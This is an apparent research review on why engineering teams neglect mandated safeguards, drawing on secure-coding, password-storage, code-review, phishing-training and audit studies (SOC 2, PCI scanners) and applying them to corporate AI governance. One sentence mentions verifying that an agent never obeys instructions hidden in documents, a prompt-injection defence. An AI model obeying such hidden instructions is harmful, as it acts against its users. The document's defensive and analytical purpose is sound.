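The formula leaves out a third choice, faking the form. Suppose the team can fill it in without running the test, at a cost of 1 and with no delay, and that reviewers notice one time in 20. With the starting values, faking has an expected cost of 1 + 0.05 × 50, or 3.5. Skipping both the test and the form costs 0.2 × 50, or 10, and complying properly costs 25 less the benefit of 3, or 22, so the team will fake the form. If the company now catches half of all missing forms, skipping costs 25, but faking still costs 3.5. Catching more missing forms would therefore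 produce more forms but no more tests. Reviewers would have to recognise more than 42 per cent of the faked forms before honest compliance had the lowest expected cost. With the shared platform, honest compliance costs 3 less the benefit of 3, or nothing, so the team has no reason to fake the form.

Teams do not know p or L and rarely calculate anything. The penalty is more likely to be an awkward meeting or a missed promotion than a fine. The formula also omits harm to users, which affects the decision only if the team cares about it or the company holds the team responsible for it.

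### Testing the explanations against each other

All four explanations can be true in one company, so finding an example of each does little to decide between them. But they predict that different teams will fall behind, and certain findings would count against each one. Means–ends decoupling is not in the table because it affects teams that comply.

| Explanation | Teams most likely to fall behind | Finding that would count against it |
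|---|---|---|
| Policy–practice decoupling | Those whose work is hard to inspect | Gaps are as wide where leaders inspect often and act on the results |
| Incentives on measured tasks | Those with the strongest delivery targets | Teams without such targets skip the same safeguards as often |
| Compliance budget | Those with the most rules to follow | Removing unrelated rules makes no difference |
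| Belief that the rule does not apply | Those whose products seem remote from known AI harms | Teams that accept the rule's relevance skip it as often |

The most useful comparison comes from the start-up's workshop, where a single team favoured some of the 14 requirements over others. The team's manager, workload and culture were the same throughout, so general indifference or overload cannot explain the difference. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos had the developers place their planned measures on a chart of impact against effort. The developers rated telling users that they are dealing with an AI, and giving them instructions, as valuable and fairly easy. They placed technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management in the low-impact, high-effort corner, labelled "Money Pit". When asked, they described the value of technical documentation apart from compliance as "negligible".

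This pattern fits the incentive account well, since the favoured requirements were those with a large b. It also partly fits the belief account, because the ratings record what developers thought a requirement was for. But eight people produced these ratings in a 90-minute workshop where the company's governance officer presented the material, and the ratings do not show what the same developers would skip under a deadline.

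Nahar and colleagues observed managers getting minimal work from data scientists, which suggests that both supervision and belief matter. In a later test by the same researchers, practitioners who read surprising stories about harm from their own systems identified more kinds of harm than those who read ordinary ones. Beliefs can therefore change even when a safeguard takes as much effort as before. However, the test measured reflection during a study session and did not track what participants built afterward.

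On this evidence, incentives and the burden of complying best explain which safeguards a team neglects, while belief probably matters more for which products are overlooked altogether. Decoupling explains why a company may tolerate the gaps for years. The compliance budget has the least direct support for AI work, but a company could test it quite easily by exempting randomly chosen teams from an unrelated rule and seeing whether they comply better with the AI mandate than teams still bound by that rule. A third group would need the same number of hours off ordinary product work, because any busy team might comply better with more time.

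### When skipping a rule is good judgement

Teams sometimes have good reason not to comply. Meyer and Rowan point out that a required curriculum may be wrong for a particular class, and a standard treatment wrong for a particular patient. AI products vary at least as much. The start-up built on other companies' models rather than training its own, so its developers struggled to find anything to do under the data-governance requirement. The EU's AI Act also provides for a simplified documentation template for small firms, but it was still unavailable 18 months after the law's enactment. Waiting for it was reasonable, particularly as the company's products were not high-risk under the Act and its leaders were preparing voluntarily.

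Suppose the safeguard in the invented example costs 25 and would spare users harm worth 4. The team is right to skip it, and a company that raises p to 0.5 forces its engineers to waste money. If the harm is worth 400, skipping the safeguard is badly wrong, but the team still skips it because its own calculation leaves out harm to users. Engineers usually know more than the governance team about how a rule fits their product, but they are poorly placed to weigh strangers' losses against their own deadline.

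A recorded exception lets the company use the engineers' knowledge without just taking their word. The team has to give reasons that someone else can check, and the governance team can learn from a run of similar requests that the rule needs rewriting. Teams will only request exceptions if the process is quick and easy. If an exception takes ten days to obtain and skipping the required work has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, a team with an excellent case will often skip the work without asking, and the governance team won't be able to distinguish that sound decision from neglect.

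## Do written standards, training and persuasion change what engineers build?

Telling engineers what to do costs a company less than inspecting their work or rebuilding their tools. Companies can do it through a written standard, a training course, a checklist, or a colleague who keeps raising the subject. Few experiments have tested these methods on AI safeguards, but security researchers have tested several of them on ordinary software. They found that a specific request made during the work has a large effect and general staff training a very small one, though even the best results left much of the code unsafe.

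### A rule of five words

A secure-coding standard is a list of rules for writing programs that attackers can't easily exploit. One of the best known, *The CERT C Coding Standard* (Seacord, 2014), sets out 98 rules for C, a programming language still used for operating systems and other basic software. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute publishes the standard online. A typical entry, CMU SEI's *MEM30-C. Do not access freed memory*, gives the rule, several pieces of code that break it, a corrected version of each, a risk rating, and a list of tools that check for violations.

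The rule itself is simple. A C program borrows blocks of memory and hands them back, or "frees" them, when it has finished. The system may then use the same block for something else. If another part of the program still holds the old address and writes to it, the program may overwrite unrelated data, and an attacker can sometimes exploit this to run code of their own. CMU SEI's first example, from a classic textbook on C, is a loop that frees a chain of records one by one:

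```
for (p = head; p != NULL; p = p->next)
    free(p);
```

Each record holds the address of the next one. The loop frees a record before looking up that address, so it reads memory it has just freed. The fix is to copy the address before freeing the record.

Anyone who knows the rule can find the mistake in two lines of code, but it is much harder to find in a real program, because the line that frees the memory and the line that uses it are usually far apart. CMU SEI describes a case from libwmf, a library for handling image files. The code asked for a larger block of memory to hold a growing list, which the system may provide by moving the data and freeing the old block. The programmer saved the new address in one variable but kept using the old address, stored in another. Adding one line fixes the mistake, but no line in the faulty passage mentions freeing anything, so a programmer who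 knows the rule well could still miss it.

Google's *High-Confidence, Scalable Secure Development*, a submission to the American standards agency NIST, uses the same rule to argue that developer education "has limits". Checking whether real C code follows the rule often requires difficult reasoning about how the whole program uses memory. Google was recommending its own alternative, removing the unsafe option from the language or library, but the checking is difficult whether or not one accepts that remedy. If a program frees memory in 10,000 places and its programmers get 99.9 per cent of them right, ten violations remain, and an attacker may need only one.

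CMU SEI rates violations of the rule as high in severity and likely to cause harm. It also marks them as neither detectable nor repairable, although it lists more than a dozen tools that catch at least some cases. The rule falls in the second of three priority levels because the scoring favours flaws that are easy to fix. A team that works through the standard level by level will therefore reach one of its most dangerous flaws only after many easier ones.

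Some AI mandates are as short as the memory rule and as hard to verify. To check that an agent never obeys instructions hidden in documents, an engineer has to trace every route by which outside text can reach the model. A rule such as "label every AI-made image" is easier to verify because one function can apply the label to everything the product generates. A written standard will probably achieve more when an engineer can follow the rule in one place in the code.

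### Asking for security in the task itself

MEM30-C is difficult even for experts. Storing passwords is a fairer test of instruction, because many developers have to do it and the correct method is well known. A careful developer puts each password through a hash function, a calculation that is very hard to reverse, and stores only the result. The developer first adds a random value called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different results, and chooses a deliberately slow function, so that someone who steals the database cannot quickly test billions of guesses.

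Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) tested 20 computer science students in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, and Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) extended the experiment to 40. The students had to complete the registration page of a university social network. Half were explicitly told to store the passwords securely, while the other half were given a task description that did not mention security. None of the 20 students without the instruction delivered a secure solution, though two attempted one and gave up. Of the 20 with the instruction, 12 achieved some level of security.

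Of the 28 students who failed, 15 said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested this claim. They posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers online. They excluded one freelancer from the analysis for suspecting that the job was a study. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, then repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew they were taking part in research.

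| Developers | Secure when asked | Secure when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real | 13 of 21 (62%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 15 of 22 (68%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the groups used different mixes of programming frameworks, but asking for security had a large effect in all three. Believing that real users would depend on the code did little to make up for not being asked. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina 2020) adds 36 company developers, who wrote significantly more secure code than the students but also did better when asked for security. Of the participants, they most resemble members of a product team, although they also knew they were in a study.

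Some of the work counted as secure was weak. The researchers counted any use of a hash function as secure, but they also scored each solution from 0 to 7, with 6 roughly matching good industry practice. Of the 13 freelancers who delivered a secure first version after an explicit request, five scored 6 and another five scored 1. The low scorers had used MD5, an outdated and very fast hash function, without a salt. If only work that roughly matched good industry practice is counted, the request raised success from two freelancers in 21 to five in 21.

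Several freelancers misunderstood the task. Eight used Base64, which rewrites text in a different set of characters and can be reversed instantly by anyone. One of them said it was "very tough to decrypt". Six used encryption, which lets anyone with the key recover every password, and almost all of them built the key from the website's name.

Ten freelancers said that the client should put security in the task description, although three of them had received a description that did. At €100, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted a job offer that mentioned security, compared with 12 of 18 for an offer that didn't. At €200, the acceptance rates were much closer, at 14 of 20 and 11 of 14. Developers evidently regarded security as extra work, as the incentive explanation would predict, and one asked for another €20 to add it.

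The researchers also posed as a client who knew little about security. If the database showed readable passwords, they asked the freelancer to store them securely, and if the entries looked scrambled, they accepted the work. Of the 18 freelancers asked to revise, 12 then used a hash function, and revising the insecure solutions took a median of about three hours. But eight other freelancers had initially delivered Base64 or encrypted passwords, and the client accepted all eight because the entries looked scrambled. A governance team that checks a safeguard by glancing at its output could make the same mistake.

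Asking developers to write a plan first does less than asking them directly for the safeguard. Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, gave 138 developers a password-storage task that did not mention security. They told some of them to write a specification, a description of how the code should behave, before they started. On the same seven-point scale, this group averaged 1.03 and the rest 0.47. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but more than half of the developers who wrote a specification still scored zero, and only two of the 138 reached 6. These were online recruits, and some misread the task, so the averages probably understate what professionals would do. Still, the experiment suggests that requiring a design document may not produce the safeguard if the engineers writing it don't know what it should contain.

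All these results come from a time when people wrote code by hand. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) repeated the password task with 21 students and 80 freelancers who could use AI assistants. Participants received a security instruction, an instruction to use an AI tool, both, or neither. Many used AI without being told to, and, as in the earlier studies, participants often neglected security unless the task asked for it. The security instruction significantly improved the freelancers' scores, and adding the instruction to use AI did not weaken this effect. Freelancers who received both instructions scored higher than participants who used no AI. The student sessions took place in 2023, so they reveal little about current assistants. Written instructions to AI agents that do the whole job raise separate questions.

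### Prompts and checklists for reviewers

Most companies have a second engineer review each code change before it enters the product. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether instructions help reviewers catch security flaws. They recruited 150 people, most of them working software engineers, and showed each 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two planted flaws. It wrote users' private details to an error log and protected passwords with MD5.

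One group's instructions did not mention security. A second group was asked to focus on it. Two more groups were asked the same and given a checklist, one with 22 items and the other with only the seven that applied to this code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the planted flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log leak | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
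| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with seven-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues summarise the benefit as an eightfold increase in the probability of finding a flaw. The figure is actually a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), which looks larger than the change in probability. For the weak hash, the request roughly tripled the chance of detection, still a large improvement from one sentence of instruction. The increase was larger for the log leak, but it rests on a single reviewer in the first group.

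The checklists added no statistically significant benefit, even when they contained only relevant items. With about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, reports an experiment with 70 participants in which a step-by-step checklist helped inexperienced reviewers find more errors in simple code, but not in a complex task. Braz and colleagues also cite a study of real projects in which outside hackers were almost three times as likely to find a new flaw if the developers had not followed a checklist. Careful teams may be more willing to complete a checklist, so the checklist may not have caused the difference.

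The reviewers' explanations suggest that they missed flaws through both inattention and lack of knowledge. In the group without instructions, some had focused on the code's structure and readability, and one thought a separate security assessment would cover cryptography. A request can redirect reviewers' attention. Among those who had received the request and still missed the weak hash, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience, which a request can't supply. The one uninstructed reviewer who noticed the log leak worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about exactly this mistake. This is only one case, but it suggests that narrow reminders about a known local error may work where general awareness does not.

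A prompt also has more effect in an experiment than it would at work. Reviewers who hear that a study concerns security can guess that the code contains a flaw, and they do the task only once. In ordinary work they might see the same prompt above dozens of harmless changes and start to skip it. Hallett and colleagues cite this "security fatigue" as a reason for trying specifications instead of constant prompts. The concern fits the idea of a compliance budget, but none of these experiments repeated the prompt often enough to measure fatigue.

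### When the warning arrives

Timing may matter as much as wording. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes Infer, a tool that examines code without running it and reports likely bugs. At first the Infer team ran it overnight on all of Facebook's Android code, picked out problems by hand, and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none. The team then changed Infer to comment on new code during review, and developers fixed more than 70 per cent of the problems it reported, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms had stayed the same.

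A developer whose change is under review still remembers how the code works and has to edit it anyway. If the warning arrives later, as an item on a list, the developer has to stop other work and recall old code, which someone else may have written. The late warning therefore raises *c*, the engineering cost in the earlier formula, even though the bug is identical.

Facebook's comparison was not randomised, and several things changed at once. The overnight list covered old code that was already running, where a fix might introduce a new fault, while the review comments covered new code. A colleague could also see the comments, which added some social pressure. Facebook employees who had built the tool reported the result. Still, a change from almost nothing to 70 per cent is too large to dismiss, and the likely explanations all support putting warnings where engineers are already working.

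For AI mandates, this counts against having a governance team periodically send managers a list of overdue assessments. A better-timed alternative would be an automated comment on the code change that first connects a product to a language model, identifying the missing log or test. This would work only for safeguards whose absence a tool can detect. A tool can detect that a chatbot has no content filter much more easily than that the team has misjudged who might be harmed.

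The fix rate alone can also overstate how many gaps are closed, because it excludes those the tool misses. If a tool detects half of the missing safeguards and engineers fix 70 per cent of those it reports, 65 per cent of the gaps remain.

### Annual training

Completion of mandatory courses is easy to count, and companies like to report it, as Microsoft does for its business-conduct training. The largest recent workplace test of such training concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get a password or access to a system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system, and recorded who fell for them.

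All employees had to take a yearly security course, but the researchers found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken it and how well they did. If the course worked and its effect faded, those who had just finished it should have done better. The researchers also randomly assigned employees to receive either no further training or one of several kinds that appeared immediately after a mistake. On average, those assigned to the training failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than those assigned to none.

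The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about updating an Outlook password, while about 31 per cent clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. In at least three-quarters of the training sessions, people spent a minute or less on the page. Employees who completed an interactive version were less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with, since the exercise was optional.

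The trial studied employees in general, and its results don't transfer directly to engineers. Clicking on a link takes a second and is usually a mistake, whereas a product team decides over days or weeks whether to build a safeguard. A course for engineers might also teach a skill they lack, such as how to test a chatbot against attacks, and the reviewers who missed the weak hash did lack knowledge. The trial still undermines the assumption that completing a course reasonably indicates safer behaviour. To claim that its AI training makes engineers behave more safely, a company would have to compare what trained and untrained teams build.

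The password and code-review studies also give little reason to rely on general experience. Among the freelancers, neither years of programming in Java nor having worked on password storage before made a detectable difference, although the sample was too small to reveal anything but a large effect. Among the reviewers, keeping up with security news did not predict who found the flaws, but those who said they actively considered vulnerabilities while writing their own code were more likely to find the log leak. This suggests that habit matters more than information, and a course is too short to form a habit.

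### Champions and the people they have to persuade

Many companies try to build the habit through champions, but the evidence that champions change what teams build is much weaker than the evidence for explicit requests. None of the experiments described here compared teams given a champion with teams left without one. The idea is still sensible, because a champion knows the product, can answer questions quickly, and may have more credibility with colleagues than a central office.

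Comparing teams that have a champion with teams that don't would be misleading, because volunteers tend to come from teams that already care about the subject and would probably have better safeguards anyway. A volunteer scheme could also neglect indifferent teams, as the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study sometimes did. Appointing champions in every team would include the indifferent ones, but an appointed champion may have neither interest nor spare time. A company that plans to introduce champions gradually could choose at random which teams go first, then inspect both groups' products after six months.

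Champions also differ from the people they are meant to influence. Nahar and colleagues note that motivated practitioners are more likely to volunteer for studies of responsible AI tools, so a tool can look effective in a study and fail with everyone else. They therefore advertised their own experiment as a study of how people evaluate machine-learning models, without stressing ethics, and screened out many applicants who showed a strong interest in ethics. Of the 29 practitioners in the final analysis, they classified only five as champions, and another seven followed responsible AI procedures mainly because their employers required it. The rest were newcomers to responsible AI, people who called it important but did little about it, and two who openly rejected it.

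Each participant filled in two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment for a project of their own, listing possible harms and ways to reduce them. They did the first part without help. For the second, they saw two short stories, written by a language model, about harm from a system like theirs. Some participants saw plain stories that the model wrote from a single instruction. The others saw stories from a longer process that selected for surprise, severity and concrete detail, like the one about the neglected lift. Both kinds were about the same length.

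| Average per participant | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first part, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second part, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first part | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second part | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Participants with vivid stories spent three times as long on the second part as on the first, partly because they finished the first part quickly. A fairer comparison is between the two groups on the second part, where vivid stories doubled the time. The increase in new categories of harm is more interesting, because a person can spend longer on a form without having any new ideas. One participant, who worked on code generation, began by saying that the field's societal harms were very low, spent two minutes on the first part, and listed nothing.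 After reading the stories, the same person called one implausible but accepted that such a system could work worse for code not written in English.

The five champions listed much the same harms whichever stories they saw. Most were already thinking hard about the task, so the stories added little. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that a company should test its persuasion on the teams that ignore its emails rather than on the volunteers who come to its workshops.

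Nahar and colleagues measured engagement, and nobody inspected the participants' products. A longer list of harms is useful only if the harms are realistic and someone acts on them. In a separate check, 89 per cent of the vivid stories counted as relevant to the system, compared with 98 per cent of the plain stories, partly because some vivid ones were too dramatic. Vivid stories could therefore direct effort towards unlikely disasters and away from common problems. The stories always came in the second part of the study, so practice or tiredness may have affected both groups, but this can't explain the difference between them.

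Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. All six from the vivid-story group described changes, such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection or adding checks before training a model. The three from the other group reported little or nothing beyond general plans. The replies are encouraging, but people with something to report are more likely to answer, and developers' accounts of their own work are unreliable. In the freelancer study, 30 people said they stored passwords securely even when nobody asked them to, but 14 of them had just submitted insecure code.

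### Which instruction works, on whom, and for how long

The methods differ in size of effect, but they also differ in how long anyone watched the results.

| Method | Best available result | How long researchers followed it | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request in the task | 62% secure, against 19% | One task | Freelancers, with similar effects in students and company developers |
| Explicit request in code review | 61% found the weak hash, against 21% | One review | Mostly professional engineers |
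| Checklist added to the request | No clear further gain | One review | Mostly professional engineers |
| Specification written first | 1.03 points out of 7, against 0.47 | One task | Developers recruited online |
| Warning during code review | Over 70% fixed, against almost none | Continuing use at one company | Facebook engineers |
| Vivid stories of harm | 1.38 new categories of harm, against 0.31 | One session, with nine replies after two months | AI practitioners, few of them champions |
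| Phishing training after a mistake | 1.7 percentage points fewer failures | Eight months | Hospital employees |

The methods with the largest effects reach an engineer during the task and concern that task. For most of them, nobody knows whether the effect would last through a hundred repetitions. Facebook's warnings are the exception, because the tool kept delivering them and the company did not have to rely on anyone's memory. The experiments support putting a requirement in today's work order, but not relying on a written AI mandate that an engineer read during induction, even if the wording is the same.

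The wording of a request probably matters too. Some developers told to "store the passwords securely" used Base64 or unsalted MD5 because each decided what "securely" meant. Naming an approved method might have prevented this, though the password studies did not test that. Among students who attempted security, those using Spring, a framework with built-in support for password storage, did much better, and all but one of them scored 6. For an AI agent, an instruction to "record the user, the time and the tool for every action, using the shared logging library" leaves much less room for this kind of error than "keep appropriate logs".

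What works also depends on the engineer. An explicit request helps engineers who have the skill but regard safety as someone else's job or aren't thinking about it. It does less for those who lack the knowledge, who need help with the method. Vivid stories seem most useful for people who think the subject has nothing to do with them, and may do little for engineers who already champion safety.

Even where instruction works well, many products still lack adequate safeguards. If an explicit request worked as well on product teams as it did on the freelancers studied by Naiakshina and colleagues, a company with 200 chatbots would go from 38 with some form of the safeguard to about 124. The number meeting the stricter standard of good practice would rise from about 19 to 48. Some of the remaining teams would have ignored the request and others would believe they had met it, and the company could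 tell them apart only by inspecting the products.

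## Do audits such as SOC 2 change engineering practice, or only the paperwork?

A company that can't inspect every product can pay an outside auditor, who doesn't share the product team's deadline, to inspect some of them. Engineers who expect questions about a safeguard have a reason to build it, but also a reason to tidy the records before the auditor arrives. SOC 2 is the audit many software companies know best, but there is no direct evidence of its effect on security. Evidence from similar audits is mixed. Better testing by financial auditors seems to have prevented some data breaches, but payment-card security scanners certified websites that researchers had deliberately made unsafe.

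### Inside a SOC 2 examination

Audits such as SOC 2 exist because a supplier's customers can't all inspect it themselves. Capital One, an American bank, keeps account balances on computers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS) and, like many other AWS customers, needs to know that its data is safe there. Schoenfeld (2020) explains in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* that AWS could not let each customer in without serious disruption. AWS instead pays the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine its controls (roughly, its safeguards) and report to its business customers.

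A SOC 2 examination uses criteria that the AICPA publishes under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 covers security, and management decides whether to add the others. The criteria set aims, such as keeping unauthorised people out of a system, and the company chooses how to meet them. Management describes the system it wants examined and lists the controls that meet each criterion. AWS listed 92 controls. The auditor can object that a control is too weak for its criterion, but otherwise tests the company against its own commitments.

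RSI Security's *Your Guide to Attestation Services and SOC 2 Audits* distinguishes two types of SOC 2 report. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated over a period, typically six to twelve months. Type 2 is much better evidence about daily work, since a company can write an excellent procedure the week before a Type 1 examination and never use it.

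Auditors test whether a control operates as described by questioning staff, watching them work, inspecting records and sometimes repeating a procedure themselves. When a control operates thousands of times a year, they check a sample. For example, if a company makes 2,000 code changes in a year and promises that a second engineer approves each one, the auditor might pick 25 changes at random and look for the approvals.

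| Share of changes without approval | Chance that the sample of 25 shows no failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 78% |
| 3% | 47% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.4% |

With a sample of this size, an auditor will almost certainly detect a control that fails one time in five. But if 60 of the 2,000 changes went out unapproved, the auditor has nearly an even chance of seeing none of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to check about 100 changes. If an engineer bypassed the change system, the change may not be on the list the auditor samples from, so a careful auditor also checks that the list is complete.

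When the auditor finds an unapproved change, the report lists it as an "exception" beside the relevant control, often with management's reply. The auditor qualifies the overall opinion only after concluding that the company missed a criterion, so a report can contain a few exceptions and still carry an unqualified opinion. A customer who only asks whether a supplier "has SOC 2" therefore learns much less than one who reads the test results.

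Management also decides how the audit treats the company's suppliers. An appendix to Blanco and Best's (2022) written statement on health-plan cybersecurity describes two options, an inclusive method that brings a supplier's services into the examination and a carve-out method that leaves the supplier's controls out. This choice matters for AI because many products run on a model that another company trained. Under a carve-out, the report may cover who can change a chatbot's settings but not how the underlying model was tested.

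The audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor is not allowed to design or run the controls it tests, and Schoenfeld argues that this leaves it more independent than an ordinary consultant. But it can still lose the client the next year. Schoenfeld also points out that these audits are no guarantee against data breaches, and that audit firms typically cannot be held liable for a breach.

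An AI safeguard can fail at several of these steps without anyone lying. In the earlier example, a company has 200 chatbots, of which 20 have no content filter and another 20 have one that blocks nothing. A newly acquired division runs the 20 without filters, so management leaves them out of the system description. Management also words the control as "engineers install the approved filter before release". The auditor samples 25 of the remaining 180 chatbots, finds an installation record for each, and reports no failures, although only 160 of the company's 200 chatbots (80 per cent) have a working filter.

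### What the fees do and don't show

Companies spend heavily on SOC audits. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* found that about 29 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, received them. Those companies paid their accountants about $900,000 a year more in audit-related fees, an increase of 70 per cent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported paying $6.2 million for SOC audits in 2018.

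The fee estimate was already in Schoenfeld's working paper of October 2020, so it describes the market before the recent growth in AI products. It covers all SOC audits, including reports on controls over customers' financial data as well as SOC 2. The estimate is a statistical association among very large companies, and a start-up pays far less.

Schoenfeld suggests treating the fee as a minimum estimate of the audit's benefit, assuming managers wouldn't pay more than it was worth. That seems reasonable, but the benefit may be a sales contract. If customers refuse to buy without a report, a rational company will pay $900,000 for one even if engineering practice doesn't change. The law doesn't require SOC audits, and Schoenfeld himself says the penalty for not having one is lost contracts. The fees therefore show that the report is valuable to the company buying it, but not whether it makes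 anyone's data safer.

### Better financial audits and fewer breaches

No published study appears to isolate the effect of SOC 2 on data breaches. Comparing companies with and without a report would be misleading. Careful companies may seek a report early, which would make SOC 2 look effective. Companies also tend to need a report when they start winning large customers, and having those customers makes them more attractive to attackers, which could make SOC 2 look harmful.

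The closest causal evidence is about the financial audits that public companies must have. To trust a company's accounts, an auditor has to test the computer controls behind them, including who can see the data and who can change the programs. In *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, Liu (2025) asked whether improvements in this testing also prevent breaches, although that is not the main purpose of a financial audit. The effect sizes are in Liu (2023), a working-paper version with the same title.

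The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit public companies. Its inspectors check, among other things, how well an auditor tests its clients' computer controls. The PCAOB first inspected different firms in different years, so Liu could compare clients of newly inspected auditors with clients of auditors still waiting for their first inspection. After an inspection, a client's chance of a breach in a given year was 0.4 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 20 per cent.

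In another comparison, Liu followed audit firms after one of their clients had suffered a breach. The firms' clients in other states became 0.7 percentage points (about 40 per cent) less likely to have a breach, though the improvement took at least two years to appear. Auditors may have learnt what went wrong at one client and looked for it at others. *Fortifying the nonbreached* (2025) supports this explanation with interviews indicating that auditors exposed to a breach became more attentive to the same risks elsewhere.

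Both estimates are fragile. The inspection result is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually want. Breaches also began to fall in the period before the inspection. Liu suggests that some companies were already strengthening their controls, but something unrelated to the inspection could also have caused the fall. Because the breach records start in 2005, the comparison relies mainly on small audit firms. The estimated effect of auditors learning from a breach more than doubled when Liu allowed for conditions that changed differently in each state, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

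Only a quarter of the breaches involved hacking or malicious software. The rest included lost laptops, misdirected data and missing paper records. Routine checks on access and equipment could plausibly prevent many of those, but would help less against a skilled attacker or a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

In Liu's study, the reductions also tended to be larger at companies with strong internal controls and more board members on the audit committee, which receives the auditor's findings. These differences were statistically clearer among the auditors who had learnt from a breach than among those newly inspected. If the pattern is real, auditing helps most where somebody is ready to act on the results. Giving all of a company's product teams the same audit might then make adoption more uneven, because the diligent teams would improve and the indifferent ones would not.

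Companies whose auditors had learnt from a breach elsewhere also reported more weaknesses in their controls, even as their breaches fell. Thorough auditors find more weaknesses, so a governance team that celebrates a year with no findings, or a company that changes auditors after a bad report, may be favouring a less useful audit.

*Do Auditors Help Prevent Data Breaches?* (Liu, 2020), an earlier version of the research, includes a survey in which 77 per cent of auditors thought that computer-control tests also protected personal data. Auditors have an interest in giving that answer, so the breach records are stronger evidence.

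Liu's results can't substitute for a test of SOC 2. All the companies already had a financial audit, so Liu measured the effect of a better audit, not of buying one for the first time. The rules and oversight also differ. The law requires the financial audit, professional standards set much of its scope, and a public regulator inspects the auditors. A SOC 2 examination is voluntary, management selects the controls, and the AICPA relies on peer review, in which accountants check the work of other accounting firms.

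Even a regulator's inspections are hard to judge from outside. PCAOB inspectors examined audits by the four largest accounting firms and found that the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion in 26 per cent of them in the 2022 and 2023 inspection cycles, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). This rapid decline could reflect better audits or less demanding inspectors. The American Accounting Association's *Does "Catching Up" on Technology Affect the Effectiveness of Increased Regulation?* summarises a study of inspection reports from 2019 to 2024, which found that both large and small audit firms repeatedly failed to properly test automated controls and controls at service companies.

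### Certificates for deliberately broken websites

Payment-card security offers a more direct test, because researchers can build a shop with known flaws and see who certifies it. The card brands require every business that handles card data to follow a standard called PCI DSS. Smaller merchants, the great majority, prove compliance by filling in a questionnaire and passing a quarterly remote scan. Generally, only merchants with more than a million card transactions a year may need an assessor to visit.

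Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a test shop called BuggyCart with 35 flaws that they could switch on and off. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of them. They then bought scans from six commercial services for $250 to $2,995 a year. All six issued certificates while the shop still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. None of the approved scanning vendors detected SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

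Some of the scanners did detect that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. The official guidelines treat this as an automatic failure, but those services certified the shop anyway. Better detection would not have helped, because their own reports already listed the flaw. A merchant pays for a scan to get a certificate, so a service that withholds one may lose the customer, though the experiment can't show that this was the motive.

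The remaining six flaws concerned stored data, including passwords kept in an unsafe form. An outside scan cannot detect these flaws, so the merchant reports on how it stores data in the questionnaire. The freelancers who encoded passwords with Base64 and thought this was secure might well have answered in good faith that the passwords were stored safely.

Rahaman and colleagues also wrote a scanner that they could run on live shops without disrupting them. Of the 1,203 sites they checked, 94 per cent violated the standard in some way and 86 per cent had at least one violation serious enough to disqualify them. The study did not examine on-site audits, so these figures don't show how often sites fail those. A SOC 2 auditor also has access to internal records that a remote scanner can't reach. But the method of testing auditors by giving them a system with known faults does carry over. Hardly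 anyone uses it, and a company could cheaply test its own AI reviews this way by adding a chatbot with a disabled filter to the queue unannounced.

Perfect compliance would not have made the shops safe either. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined three American standards, on tax data, payment cards and the electricity grid, and found 148 problems that could arise even if an organisation followed them exactly. Experts at organisations that use the standards assessed 49 of these problems and confirmed that 36 were present in their own systems. An auditor who tests faithfully against the standards will pass all 36, because the standards themselves are at fault.

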